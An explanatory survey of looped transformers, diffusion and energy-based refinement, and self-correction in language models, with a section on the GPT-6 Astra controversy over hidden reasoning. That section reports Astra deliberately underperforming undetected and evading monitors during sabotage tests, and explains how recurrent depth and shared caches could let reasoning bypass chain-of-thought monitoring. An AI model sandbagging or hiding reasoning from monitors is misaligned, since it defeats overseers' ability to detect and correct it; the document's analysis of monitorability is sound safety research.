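The Universal Transformer (2019) looped all its layers and learned when to stop. Deep equilibrium models, from the same year, aim for the state that infinitely many loops would approach. They use a root-finding algorithm to find a fixed point, meaning a state h\* that another pass leaves unchanged:

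h\* = R(h\*, e)

Differentiating this equation gives the gradient with respect to the weights θ:

dh\*/dθ = (I − ∂R/∂h\*)⁻¹ ∂R/∂θ

Training therefore doesn't need to store the steps that led to h\*.

In 2025, Huginn and Ouro brought looping to language models with about 3 billion parameters, trained on roughly a trillion tokens or more. Huginn averaged 32 loops in training and Ouro used four, according to the 2026 blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*. Huginn can stop once another loop barely changes its predictions, while Ouro has a separate output that estimates after each loop whether to stop. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis note in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) that both models often matched much larger ordinary transformers, but that training compute rose in proportion to the number of loops.

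### Training with a random number of loops

A network that always ran eight loops in training would have no reason to produce a usable state after four or sixteen. Developers therefore often draw the number of loops T at random, for example from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and minimise the average loss over both texts and loop counts:

min_θ E[ℓ(f_θ(x; T), y)]

Computing the full gradient requires going back through every loop. Truncated backpropagation saves compute and memory by going back through only the last few loops. If each loop through N parameters takes 2N operations per token without a gradient and 6N with one, eight loops with gradients through only the last four take 4 × 2N + 4 × 6N = 32N operations per token, instead of 48N.

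Small details of this procedure affect which loop counts work at inference. Huginn's training method always ran a fixed number of loops with gradients and added a random number before them, so the network never practised with very few loops. Prairie and colleagues draw the total first, which improved results at both lower and higher loop counts. They also draw a separate number for every text in a batch, instead of one for the whole batch. For a 350-million-parameter model, this second change cut perplexity with a single loop from 168 to 18, and with eight loops from 10.4 to 10.1. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

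Truncating the gradient also limits how much a network can learn from running many loops. In early experiments that sent gradients through a small fixed number of loops, raising the mean number of loops, μ, from 8 to 32 slightly increased the loss, from 2.453 to 2.458, even though training used more compute. In models with μ = 20, sending gradients through 12 loops instead of 4 lowered the loss from 2.500 to 2.474. Prairie and colleagues therefore send gradients through μ/2 loops.

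### Why training can diverge

Looped models are prone to sudden jumps in loss, and some training runs fail completely. Prairie and colleagues explain this by separating each update into a linear part and the contribution of the attention and feed-forward layers. The linear part is

h_{t+1} = Āh_t + B̄e

Here Ā determines how much of the old state carries over and B̄ determines how the input enters. After T loops, this gives

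h_T = Ā^T h₀ + (I + Ā + … + Ā^(T−1)) B̄e

If Ā has an eigenvalue of 0.9, the starting noise in that direction shrinks to 3 per cent of its original size after 32 loops, and the input's contribution settles at about ten times its one-loop value. With an eigenvalue of 1.1, the noise grows 21-fold after 32 loops and 446-fold after 64. Gradients pass back through the same matrix, so they can explode too.

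Prairie and colleagues give a spectral norm below 1 as the condition for stability. For a general matrix, the long-run behaviour depends on the largest absolute eigenvalue, and a norm above 1 may cause only temporary growth. The two quantities are equal for the diagonal matrices that Parcae uses.

Adding e to the state makes Ā the identity matrix, which is exactly on the boundary of stability. Joining e and the state into one vector and multiplying it by a learned matrix lets training push Ā past that boundary. In experiments with this second design, the largest eigenvalue of Ā was at least 1 in the runs that diverged and stayed below 1 in the runs that converged.

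Parcae prevents this with the parameterisation

Ā = exp(ΔA), where A = −diag(exp(a))

The vector a and the step sizes Δ are learned. The entries of A are always negative, so with positive step sizes every diagonal entry of Ā lies between 0 and 1. Prairie and colleagues tried five learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.001. The unconstrained model converged only at the lowest rate, a version with extra normalisation at the two lowest, and Parcae at all five.

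The linear analysis can't guarantee stability because it leaves out most of the network. A Parcae model with 1.3 billion parameters trained normally for 150,000 steps before its hidden state exploded, even though Ā was still within its limits. The cause was a prelude layer whose output had become very large. Normalising e before it entered the loop fixed the problem.

### Results at equal size

The main comparison is between Parcae, which runs the middle third of its layers eight times, and ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters and the same training data. Core is an average score over several language benchmarks, where higher is better.

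| Parameters | Perplexity, transformer | Perplexity, Parcae | Core, transformer | Core, Parcae |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 21.48 | 19.06 | 13.00 | 14.04 |
| 370 million | 15.79 | 14.49 | 17.46 | 20.00 |
| 770 million | 13.08 | 12.49 | 22.42 | 25.07 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.95 | 11.42 | 25.45 | 28.44 |

The 770-million-parameter Parcae nearly matched the 1.3-billion-parameter transformer on Core. Its weights take up much less memory, which is useful on a phone, but it performs roughly twice as many operations per token, because running a third of its layers eight times multiplies the compute for a forward pass by about 3.3. Training it also takes about 2.4 times as much compute per token as training an ordinary transformer of the same size.

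Prairie and colleagues then fixed both the number of parameters and the training compute, so that a model with more loops had to train on fewer tokens. The best mean number of loops grew as C^0.40, where C is the training compute, and the best number of tokens grew as C^0.78. With ten times the compute, the best model uses about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as many tokens. (These can multiply to more than ten because the layers outside the loop cost the same however often it runs.)

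At every budget, looping with the best number of loops gave a lower validation loss than not looping. The benchmark results were less consistent. Across nine combinations of model size and budget, looping gave a higher Core score in four, a lower one in four and the same score in one. Looping did best at large budgets. At the largest budget for the 370-million-parameter model, the looped version scored 20.1 and the unlooped one 18.1. The comparison excludes the alternative of adding more parameters.

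### How the gain fades as loops increase

To see what happens when the number of loops changes after training, Prairie and colleagues trained models with μ between 2 and 12 and ran each with up to 24 loops. They fitted the loss with

L(T | μ, D) = E + X·N(μ)^(−x) + Y·D^(−y) + Z·exp(−zT/μ)

N(μ) is the number of parameters the model would have if every loop had its own copy of the weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first three terms add up to the lowest loss the model can reach, however many loops it runs, and training determines this minimum. The last term is the extra loss from running a limited number of loops, and it depends only on T/μ.

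If z were 4, for example, the excess would fall to 14 per cent of Z at half the mean number of loops, 2 per cent at the mean and 0.03 per cent at twice the mean. A model trained with μ = 12 would need twelve loops to get as close to its floor as a model trained with μ = 4 gets in four. Training with more loops can therefore lower the floor while making the model worse at small loop counts.

The formula predicted the loss of models outside the fit with an average error of 0.85 to 1.31 per cent. Using the measured loss at T = μ reduced the error to between 0.10 and 0.17 per cent, so most of it came from estimating the floor. An error of 1 per cent is large for comparing loop counts, because the differences between them can be small. In one 140-million-parameter model with μ = 8, going from four loops to eight lowered the loss only from 2.97 to 2.95. The exponential shape of the curve has better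 support. When the researchers fitted several formulas only to loop counts up to μ, the exponential predicted the results beyond μ with about a seventh of the error of the next-best formula.

The levelling-off near μ follows naturally from the training objective. A Poisson distribution with mean 8 gives more than 16 loops only 0.4 per cent of the time, so training does almost nothing to make the network keep improving after that. It does train the network to reach a good state after about eight loops and not to spoil it in the next few. A network can do both by approaching a fixed point. If each loop multiplies the remaining distance by a constant c below 1, the distance after T loops is proportional to c^T, so it decays exponentially. Once the state is close to the fixed point, further loops mostly recompute it. Prairie and colleagues consider this link between the decay and linear systems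 theory speculative.

### Puzzles and language

Small looped networks can benefit from many more loops than they had in training. For example, a network that learns to solve small mazes can sometimes solve larger ones by running more loops. Work in 2022 on path-independent equilibrium models connected this ability to reaching the same final state from different starting states. Huginn takes its random starting state from that work.

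Mazes suit this kind of extrapolation because one simple rule, such as filling in dead ends, works at every step. A larger maze requires applying the rule more times, and continuing to apply it after the maze is solved does no harm. Predicting the next word of ordinary text seldom involves such a rule, so a network can finish nearly all its useful work within the usual number of loops.

The Tiny Recursive Model (2025), with about 7 million parameters, repeatedly revised an answer to solve Sudoku and visual puzzles. Its success shows that repetition can replace size on such puzzles. But because it also ran many rounds in training, it is weak evidence that a model can benefit from running more rounds at inference than it did in training.

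Huginn, the main evidence for extrapolation in language models, can use 64 loops after training with a mean of 32, but its training occasionally included 64 loops, so this was within its training range. An AI-written literature summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes later work by Fu and colleagues at 318 million parameters. Their ordinary looped transformers got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. A stabilised version trained with up to twelve loops, but its performance became unpredictable beyond the number used in training.

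Recent larger models use few loops. According to the same summary, Loopie, a July 2026 model with 20 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active per token, runs its layers twice. In *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, Raschka describes the open model Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs a stack of 22 layers twice.

### What one repetition is worth

Schwethelm and colleagues compared looped and ordinary models at equal compute. They fixed the total depth at 20 layers, counting repeats, with two in the prelude, two in the coda and 16 in between. The middle 16 were either separate layers or a smaller block that ran two, four or eight times. At the same width, every version needed about the same computation per token, but the looped ones had fewer parameters.

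| Loops | Layers in the repeated block | Parameters compared with no looping | Extra loss at equal training compute (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 61% | 0.03–0.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 41% | 0.05–0.08 |
| 8 | 2 | 31% | 0.09–0.12 |

The last column compares each version at its best width for a given compute budget. More looping always increased the loss. The disadvantage remained in a later comparison with about 20 times the main experiment's largest compute budget, where the gap for four loops was 0.061 nats.

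From 116 training runs, they estimated how much a repeated block contributes with the formula

L = E + A(N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

N_once is the number of parameters used once, N_rec is the number in the repeated block, and r is the number of loops. Repeating the block would add nothing if φ were 0, and running it r times would be worth as much as having r different blocks if φ were 1. The estimate of φ was 0.46, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.41 to 0.53. By this estimate, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four loops performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model with 1 billion.

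The estimate also gives a reason to use very few loops. Since 2^0.46 is 1.38, a second pass through a block adds the equivalent of 0.38 of a new block. The fourth pass adds 0.23 and the eighth adds 0.16, although each takes as much computation as the first.

This is compatible with Parcae's gains, because Prairie and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed. If memory limits the size of a model, extra loops can be a good use of compute. If the developer can add different layers instead, these results suggest that adding them is better, at least for validation loss.

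Architecture and training method can both change φ. Hyperconnections, which carry several parallel streams of information between loops, raised it to 0.65. Truncated backpropagation lowered it to 0.38. It also lowered validation loss at equal training compute, probably because each update used less compute, which left more for additional training tokens. Developers who look only at the loss could therefore choose a training method that makes each loop less useful at inference.

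### Why looping helps reasoning more than memory

Validation loss combines many abilities, and looping doesn't help them all equally. Schwethelm and colleagues cite comparisons at equal compute in which looped models did worse than ordinary models on tests of factual knowledge but matched or beat them on reasoning tests.

A network stores facts in its weights, so a looped model with 41 per cent of the parameters has less room for them. Running the same weights again can't supply a fact that training never stored. But reasoning often needs several steps that depend on one another, and each loop adds rounds of computation for them.

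To answer a question about the birthplace of a novel's author, a network has to identify the author and then find that person's birthplace. In an ordinary transformer, the layer that stores the birthplace may run before the layer that identifies the author. The transformer would then need a second copy of the fact in a later layer, or would have to output the author's name first. A looped network runs the same layers again, so it can retrieve the birthplace on the next pass.

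The value of φ measured from validation loss may therefore understate how much looping helps reasoning. Training still has to produce a block that can use its own output in this way, and a question that takes two steps to answer may gain nothing from a tenth loop.

### GPT-6 Astra and hidden reasoning

Looping became a public controversy in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique would make OpenAI's Astra model reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that an anonymous source claimed the technique was recurrent depth. "Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning in hidden states that people can't read.

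Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny the use of recurrence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that OpenAI researchers said they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and that Pachocki promised more details later. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops.

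Kahn also writes that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Schwethelm and colleagues, however, found that their looped models needed more training compute than ordinary ones to reach the same loss, though fewer parameters.

Running the same layers more times could make a model's safety harder to monitor. Developers read a model's chain of thought to detect cheating, deception or attempts to escape restrictions, and the more steps a model can perform in hidden states, the fewer it has to write down.

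Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* measures the longest chain of operations that information can pass through without becoming text. For an ordinary transformer, this is roughly

layers × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

where d is the width of the network, n is the context length, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With d = 16,384 and n = 131,072, each layer contributes 90 operations, so 120 layers give a depth of 10,800. Running 60 such layers twice gives the same depth, while running them 32 times gives 172,800. Redwood Research found no open model with written reasoning that exceeded 17,000.

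A looped model is therefore not necessarily harder to monitor than an ordinary one. Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model may also need fewer written steps. At the same total depth, there is no clear reason to expect the looped model to leave more of its reasoning unwritten.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the number of loops could be adjustable and that OpenAI may have set it low for now. Pachocki's statement describes the depth in use and doesn't exclude a model that could run much deeper. Parcae's results suggest that adding loops at inference would bring little benefit unless training had included higher loop counts. But a developer could include higher counts in the original training or in a short period of fine-tuning. Parcae's models are also far smaller than Astra, so the results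 may not apply to it.

Even doubling the number of times the layers run could matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of the tasks a model can do without written reasoning. By that estimate, twice as many layers would make those tasks about six times as long. However, the estimate has several confounders, and repeated layers probably add less than new ones.

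A limit on loops per token may also fail to limit the hidden reasoning in a whole answer. In an ordinary transformer, each layer reads only the attention data that the same layer stored for earlier tokens, so results from the last layer can reach the first only through a written token. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes looped designs that share this stored data across loops. The first loop on a new token could then read what the last loop computed for an earlier one, so hidden reasoning could continue from token to token even if the visible text were only filler. The public statements about Astra don't establish whether it shares data this way.

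Astra did turn out to be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. It told Axios, in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional.

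OpenAI denies that looping caused the decline. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that OpenAI alignment researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the decline to models' greater intelligence, not to "architecture changes". Pachocki (2026) gives three causes in *An Alien Mind*. Models now mix reasoning with tool use and with communication that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down. The essay doesn't mention recurrent depth.

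Redwood Research considers the cause unclear and thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing substantially. Pachocki's third cause doesn't exclude this, because extra depth is one way for a model to do more without writing. OpenAI could test the explanation by comparing Astra with an unlooped model of similar ability, or by running Astra with fewer loops and measuring how much more it writes. Outside researchers can't do either without access to the weights. Redwood Research proposes that companies at least publish their models' depth, which they can calculate before training.

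## Refining a whole answer over several steps

Some networks refine a complete draft of an image or passage, and any part of it can still change at each step, whereas a looped transformer refines hidden states to produce a single token. The main examples are diffusion models, which start from pure noise and gradually remove it. They dominate image, audio and video generation.

### Learning to remove noise

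To train a diffusion model, developers take a clean example x, add random noise of strength σ and train a network D_θ to recover the original. The loss is

L(θ) = E ‖D_θ(x + σε; σ) − x‖²

where ε is Gaussian noise and the average runs over examples, noise and noise levels. (Developers usually give some noise levels more weight than others.) The squared error is lowest when the network outputs the average of all the clean examples that could have produced the noisy input, weighted by their probability. With little noise, this average is close to the original. With a lot of noise, it is a blur of many different images.

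Generation starts at a high noise level and follows a differential equation down to zero. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, write it in terms of the gradient of the noisy data's log-probability. An ideal denoiser supplies this gradient as (D(x; σ) − x)/σ², so the version without added randomness becomes

dx/dσ = (x − D_θ(x; σ))/σ

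where x is now the current noisy draft. A simple solver moves from σ to a lower noise level σ′ with

x′ = (σ′/σ) x + (1 − σ′/σ) D_θ(x; σ)

Each step keeps part of the draft and replaces the rest with the network's current guess. Each training example involves only one noise level and one pass through the network, so training doesn't fix the sequence of steps, and whoever runs the model can choose how many to use.

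A one-dimensional example shows how repeated denoising refines an answer. If the data are −1 or +1 with equal probability, the ideal denoiser is tanh(x/σ²), where σ is the noise level. Sampling starts at x = 5 with σ = 10, and each step halves the noise except the last, which takes it to zero. One pass gives 0.05, close to the average of the two possible values and far from both. Three passes give 0.21, five give 0.91, and six give 1.00, so a seventh would not improve the answer.

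Smaller steps reduce the error that comes from taking large steps, called discretisation error, but they don't remove the mistakes a real network makes in denoising. The point where adding steps stops helping depends on the task. For image generation, Ma and colleagues found that the gains usually flatten after a few dozen steps. For depth estimation, *Scaling Properties of Diffusion Models for Perceptual Tasks* reported in 2024 that errors kept falling as a power law from 1 to 100 steps.

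### Searching for better noise

Ma and colleagues therefore used extra compute to choose the noise. Sampling with the equation above is deterministic, so the starting noise determines the image, and some starting points lead to better images than others. They tried three ways of searching, each guided by a scorer:

- **Random search** generates an image from each of many starting noises and keeps the best.
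- **Zero-order search** tries several noises at a fixed distance from the current one, moves to the best and repeats.
- **Search over paths** partly denoises several images, adds different fresh noise to each, denoises them a little further than before and keeps the best. It repeats this until no noise is left.

The table shows results for random search with FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, on the 200 prompts of DrawBench. Without search, each image took 30 passes. The search used 2,880 passes, enough for 96 candidates. The scorers measure visual appeal (Aesthetic), agreement with the prompt (CLIPScore) and predicted human preference (ImageReward), and the ensemble averages the rankings from all three. The last column is a rating out of 100 from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the search did not use.

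| Scorer used in the search | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting for visual appeal made images match their prompts slightly less well, and selecting for prompt match made them slightly less appealing. This is reward over-optimisation in image generation. On a benchmark that tests whether images show the right colours, shapes and textures, selecting for visual appeal lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58, while selecting with ImageReward raised it to 0.74. The ensemble gained about four points on the independent rating but used roughly a hundred times the compute.

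The two more localised searches scored slightly lower than random search on DrawBench. They had an advantage on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, where random search made images easier to recognise but less varied. The scorer rated each image separately, so its scores did not reward variety. Staying near the original noise limited the loss of variety.

Search can also make up for a smaller model. PixArt-Σ with search matched FLUX's CLIPScore and ImageReward with about 9 per cent of the compute FLUX needs for one image, and its Gemini rating was slightly higher. On ImageNet, however, search could not make up the difference for a small model whose images were much worse to begin with. Niu and colleagues list several later search methods for diffusion models and note that their benefit still depends on the quality of the evaluator.

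### Moving the steps back into training

Distillation instead trains a generator to do in a few passes what the original model does in dozens. In the example above, a one-pass student has to learn that a sample starting at 5 ends at +1, although the best single denoising guess is 0.05.

*An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) describes the main approaches to generating images in fewer steps. Progressive distillation repeatedly halves the number of steps, so eight rounds take a sampler from 1,024 steps to four. A consistency model learns to map every point on a denoising path directly to the path's endpoint. Distribution matching distillation does not use the paths and instead trains the generator so that its images as a group resemble the teacher's. *Image Generation Models* (2026) attributes a hundredfold speed-up to that method.

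These methods use one extra training run to reduce the computation needed for each image, but they also limit how much adding steps later can help. *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* (2026) trained a generator for up to four steps and found that further steps did not improve its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better).

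*Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) ran one-step and multistep models at both settings:

| Model | Designed for | FID, 1 step | FID, 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMF | One step | 3.85 | 5.62 |
| SoFlow | One step | 3.97 | 11.56 |
| MeanFlow | One step | 10.00 | 7.74 |
| RAE | Many steps | 317.55 | 2.61 |
| SiT | Many steps | 22.44 | 3.83 |
| SD3.5 | Many steps | 186.03 | 20.14 |
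| FLUX.1 | Many steps | 196.95 | 25.67 |

The best one-step model almost equals SiT at 25 steps and trails RAE by 1.24 points. The FID of 1.11 in the latent-rollout paper's title suggests that few-step generators can now do very well on FID, although scores from different set-ups aren't strictly comparable. But FID may understate how much quality is lost by using a single step. All seven models improved at 25 steps on the benchmark's three other measures, which cover recognisability, agreement with the prompt and predicted human preference.

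### Filling gaps in text in any order

Gaussian noise doesn't suit words, so most diffusion language models hide tokens instead. A masked diffusion model sees a text in which each token has been hidden with probability t, and predicts the missing ones. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, give the loss as

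L = E_t [ (1/t) Σ −log p_θ(x_i | visible tokens) ]

where the sum runs over the hidden tokens. This is an upper bound on the text's negative log-probability. It also equals the average loss of predicting the tokens one by one in a random order, so the model has to learn to fill every possible pattern of gaps. A text of ten tokens has 1,023 such patterns, while a left-to-right model trains on only ten of them.

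Many of these extra tasks are unreasonably hard. If a text contains two large primes and their product, filling in the product is easy, but filling in both primes requires factoring. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar result for simple random puzzles, assuming a conjecture from statistical physics. A left-to-right model could learn these puzzles easily, yet at some masking rates no efficient algorithm can fill many of the gaps. The effect is milder in ordinary text, where a masked model's loss was 3.17 when it predicted tokens from left to right and 3.25 when it predicted them in random order.

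At inference, the model can avoid the hard gaps by filling the easy ones first. This helps only because the model is worse at some gaps than at others. If its predictions were perfect for every pattern of gaps, every order would give the same distribution over complete texts, by the chain rule.

Kim and colleagues compared three rules for choosing which position to fill next. The simplest picks a position at random, another picks the position whose top candidate has the highest probability, and the third picks the position with the largest margin in probability between its top two candidates. If the top two digits in one Sudoku cell have probabilities 0.49 and 0.48, and those in another have 0.48 and 0.10, the highest-probability rule fills the first cell even though its top two digits are almost equally likely, while the margin rule fills the second.

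The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. The hard Sudokus need strategies or backtracking that the training puzzles did not.

| Model and order | Sudoku | Hard Sudoku | Zebra (logic puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, random order | 6.9 | 3.6 | 76.9 |
| Masked, highest probability | 18.5 | 9.4 | 98.5 |
| Masked, largest margin | 89.5 | 49.9 | 98.3 |
| Token by token, no order given | 9.7 | not reported | 80.3 |
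| Token by token, trained on a good order | 87.2 | 32.6 | 91.2 |

For Sudoku, the masked model had 6 million parameters and the token-by-token model had 42 million. The three masked rows use the same weights, so the rise from 7 to 89 per cent comes entirely from the inference procedure. Such a large effect is less likely in prose, where left to right is already a good order.

Filling several gaps at once saves time but can produce inconsistent text, because the model chooses each token without seeing the others it is adding. If a two-word gap could equally well hold "New York" or "Los Angeles", independent choices give "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. More steps reduce such errors, but a plain masked model never changes a token it has filled, so extra steps stop helping once it fills one token per step. Remasking lets the model hide and rewrite those tokens. *How To Build A Modern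 Diffusion Language Model* (2026) reports that, with remasking, MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human text, rose from 0.40 at 1,024 steps to 0.66 at 4,096. Plain masked diffusion scored 0.04 and a token-by-token model 0.76.

### Speed and quality against token-by-token models

Masked diffusion models need more training compute than token-by-token models to reach the same loss. A widely cited estimate put the difference at 16 times. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models and found a similar multiple, 17.8, when they scored the diffusion models in random orders, which nobody uses at inference. The multiple fell to 12.8 when they scored the same models in the order used at inference.

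Most large diffusion language models now write blocks of text from left to right and use diffusion only within each block. This design, combined with an architecture that needs less compute, reduced the multiple further, to 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 for blocks of four. Training with small blocks takes less compute partly because it is closer to ordinary left-to-right prediction, but small blocks also leave fewer tokens to generate in parallel.

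Developers can avoid most of this training by converting an existing model. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company turned Gemma 4, a mixture-of-experts model with 25.2 billion parameters, into a diffusion model using less than 10 per cent of the original training tokens. DiffusionGemma writes blocks of 256 tokens and starts each block from random tokens instead of masks. At every step it predicts the whole block, keeps the most confident predictions and replaces the rest with new random tokens. Tokens kept at one step can still change later. The model stops when its predictions are confident and have stayed the same for two steps, which takes about 12 steps on average.

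The table compares the percentage of problems solved, with reasoning turned on. Mercury 2 is a commercial diffusion model.

| | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma | DiffusionGemma run token by token | Mercury 2, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 88.3 | 69.1 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.3 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.1 | 69.1 | 71.4 | 79.4 |
| HumanEval | 98.8 | 94.5 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
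| Tokens per second | 303 | 1,479 | 204 | 600 |

DiffusionGemma is almost five times as fast as Gemma 4, even when Gemma 4 drafts several tokens ahead. It scores slightly lower than Gemma 4 on easy programming tasks and 19 points lower on the AIME. Running the same weights token by token recovers 15 of those points, so most of the loss comes from how the model generates text rather than from abilities it lost in conversion. DiffusionGemma also writes shorter answers, which may explain part of the difference. Mercury 2, also a diffusion model, matches Gemma 4 on some of these tests, but its size and training are unknown.

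The network processes each token about 13 times, with 12 steps per block and one more pass to store the result. It is still faster than ordinary Gemma 4 when serving one user, because the graphics processor spends most of its time moving weights from memory, so a pass over 256 tokens takes only 3.2 times as long as a pass over one. With many users, the processor can share each transfer of weights among their requests, and at around 32 simultaneous requests ordinary Gemma 4 begins to produce more tokens in total.

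DiffusionGemma also shows how training can replace some inference steps. After supervised fine-tuning, its scores kept rising up to 192 steps per block. Google DeepMind then combined reinforcement learning with distillation from the model's own long denoising runs. This raised the average score on two benchmarks by 10 points and nearly quadrupled the number of tokens per pass. After this training, the gains from extra steps tailed off after 48 steps per block.

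### Improving an answer by gradient descent

A denoiser gives a direction for improving a draft but no score for the result. An energy-based model learns a score, called the energy, for each pair of a context x and a candidate answer ŷ. Lower energy means a better fit, so the slope of the energy shows how to improve the candidate:

ŷ_{i+1} = ŷ_i − α ∇E_θ(x, ŷ_i)

Here α is the step size, and the gradient is with respect to the candidate, not the weights. In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) train a transformer to compute E. They start from a random candidate, take two or three of these steps and compare the result with the correct answer using an ordinary loss. For language, the candidate is a probability distribution over the next token. They can then use the same energy to choose among several finished candidates without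 a separate verifier.

Training takes a lot of computation because the loss depends on a gradient, so updating the weights requires a gradient of a gradient. For a network with N parameters, one refinement step takes about 2N operations per token for the forward pass and 4N for each of two backward passes. The design also doubles the sequence length, which brings the total to 20N. Two refinement steps take 40N, or 6.7 times the usual 6N.

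In experiments with up to 800 million parameters, the new models' loss fell up to 35 per cent faster than an ordinary transformer's as the amount of training data or other resources grew. The advantage was slight when measured against training compute. At inference, taking more steps and choosing among candidates improved perplexity by up to 29 per cent. The ordinary transformer gained nothing, but it had only one pass per token and was too small to benefit from written reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that energy descent beats other uses of inference compute. Training became unstable beyond three steps. When many different answers were possible, the models tended to average them, which produced blurred images.

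Three of those researchers later applied the idea to the hidden states of a small looped network. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.9 per cent accuracy on extremely hard Sudokus, with 345 times less inference compute than the next-best model. The network stops when the slope of the energy is close to zero. Because it can settle on a wrong answer, training rewards settling on correct answers and penalises settling on wrong ones. To avoid averaging, the method runs several candidates for each puzzle and trains only the one closest to a valid solution.

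Gradient descent helps only if lower energy means a better answer. *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (2026) found almost no correlation (r = 0.073) between final energy and error on arithmetic. In such a case, further steps lower the energy without making the answer more accurate.

### Language models that revise their own text

An ordinary language model can also refine a draft if a prompt asks it to criticise its answer and write a better one, but early results were poor. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying.

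The reason is partly arithmetic. Let a be the share of first drafts that are correct, c the chance that a revision repairs a wrong draft, and d the chance that it spoils a correct one. Accuracy after one revision is

a′ = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

Suppose each revision corrects a wrong answer with probability c = 0.2 and spoils a right one with probability d = 0.1. After one revision, a model that starts at 40 per cent accuracy rises to 48 per cent, but one that starts at 80 per cent falls to 76. If c and d stay the same, repeated revision brings both models towards c/(c + d), or 67 per cent. To gain from revision, a model that is usually right must therefore correct wrong answers at a much higher rate than it spoils right ones. That is difficult when it revises with the same weights that produced the error and has no new information.

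External feedback changes both rates. If a reliable test shows which drafts are wrong, the model can leave the correct ones alone, so d becomes zero. Accuracy in the example then rises from 80 to 84 per cent after one revision and to 93 after five. An error message can also raise c by showing what went wrong. If the test is weak, some wrong drafts pass and the model never revises them.

Models can sometimes notice their own errors, however. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in the reasoning of open-weight models. The models often corrected these mistakes as they continued writing, even when they had not been trained in long reasoning. The researchers conclude that reasoning training strengthens an ability that was already there. Planted mistakes may be easier for a model to notice than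 its own, which it probably judged plausible when it wrote them.

Reinforcement learning on final answers should raise c and lower d, and it led DeepSeek's R1-Zero to check its own work. But *Computational Thinking Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such self-checking as rare and unaided correction as still weak. Rewarding the final answer also doesn't require the model to learn correction, since a model that gets its first draft right and never changes it receives the same reward as one that fixes a wrong draft.

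## Search at inference and training on its results

Revision and search leave a model's weights unchanged, but training the model on the improved answers can make part of the gain permanent. If the retrained network then guides a better search, the cycle can repeat. Game-playing programs have made large gains this way.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play, knowing only the rules. Its network reads a board position and gives two outputs. One is p, a probability for each possible move. The other is v, an estimate of the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training runs as follows:

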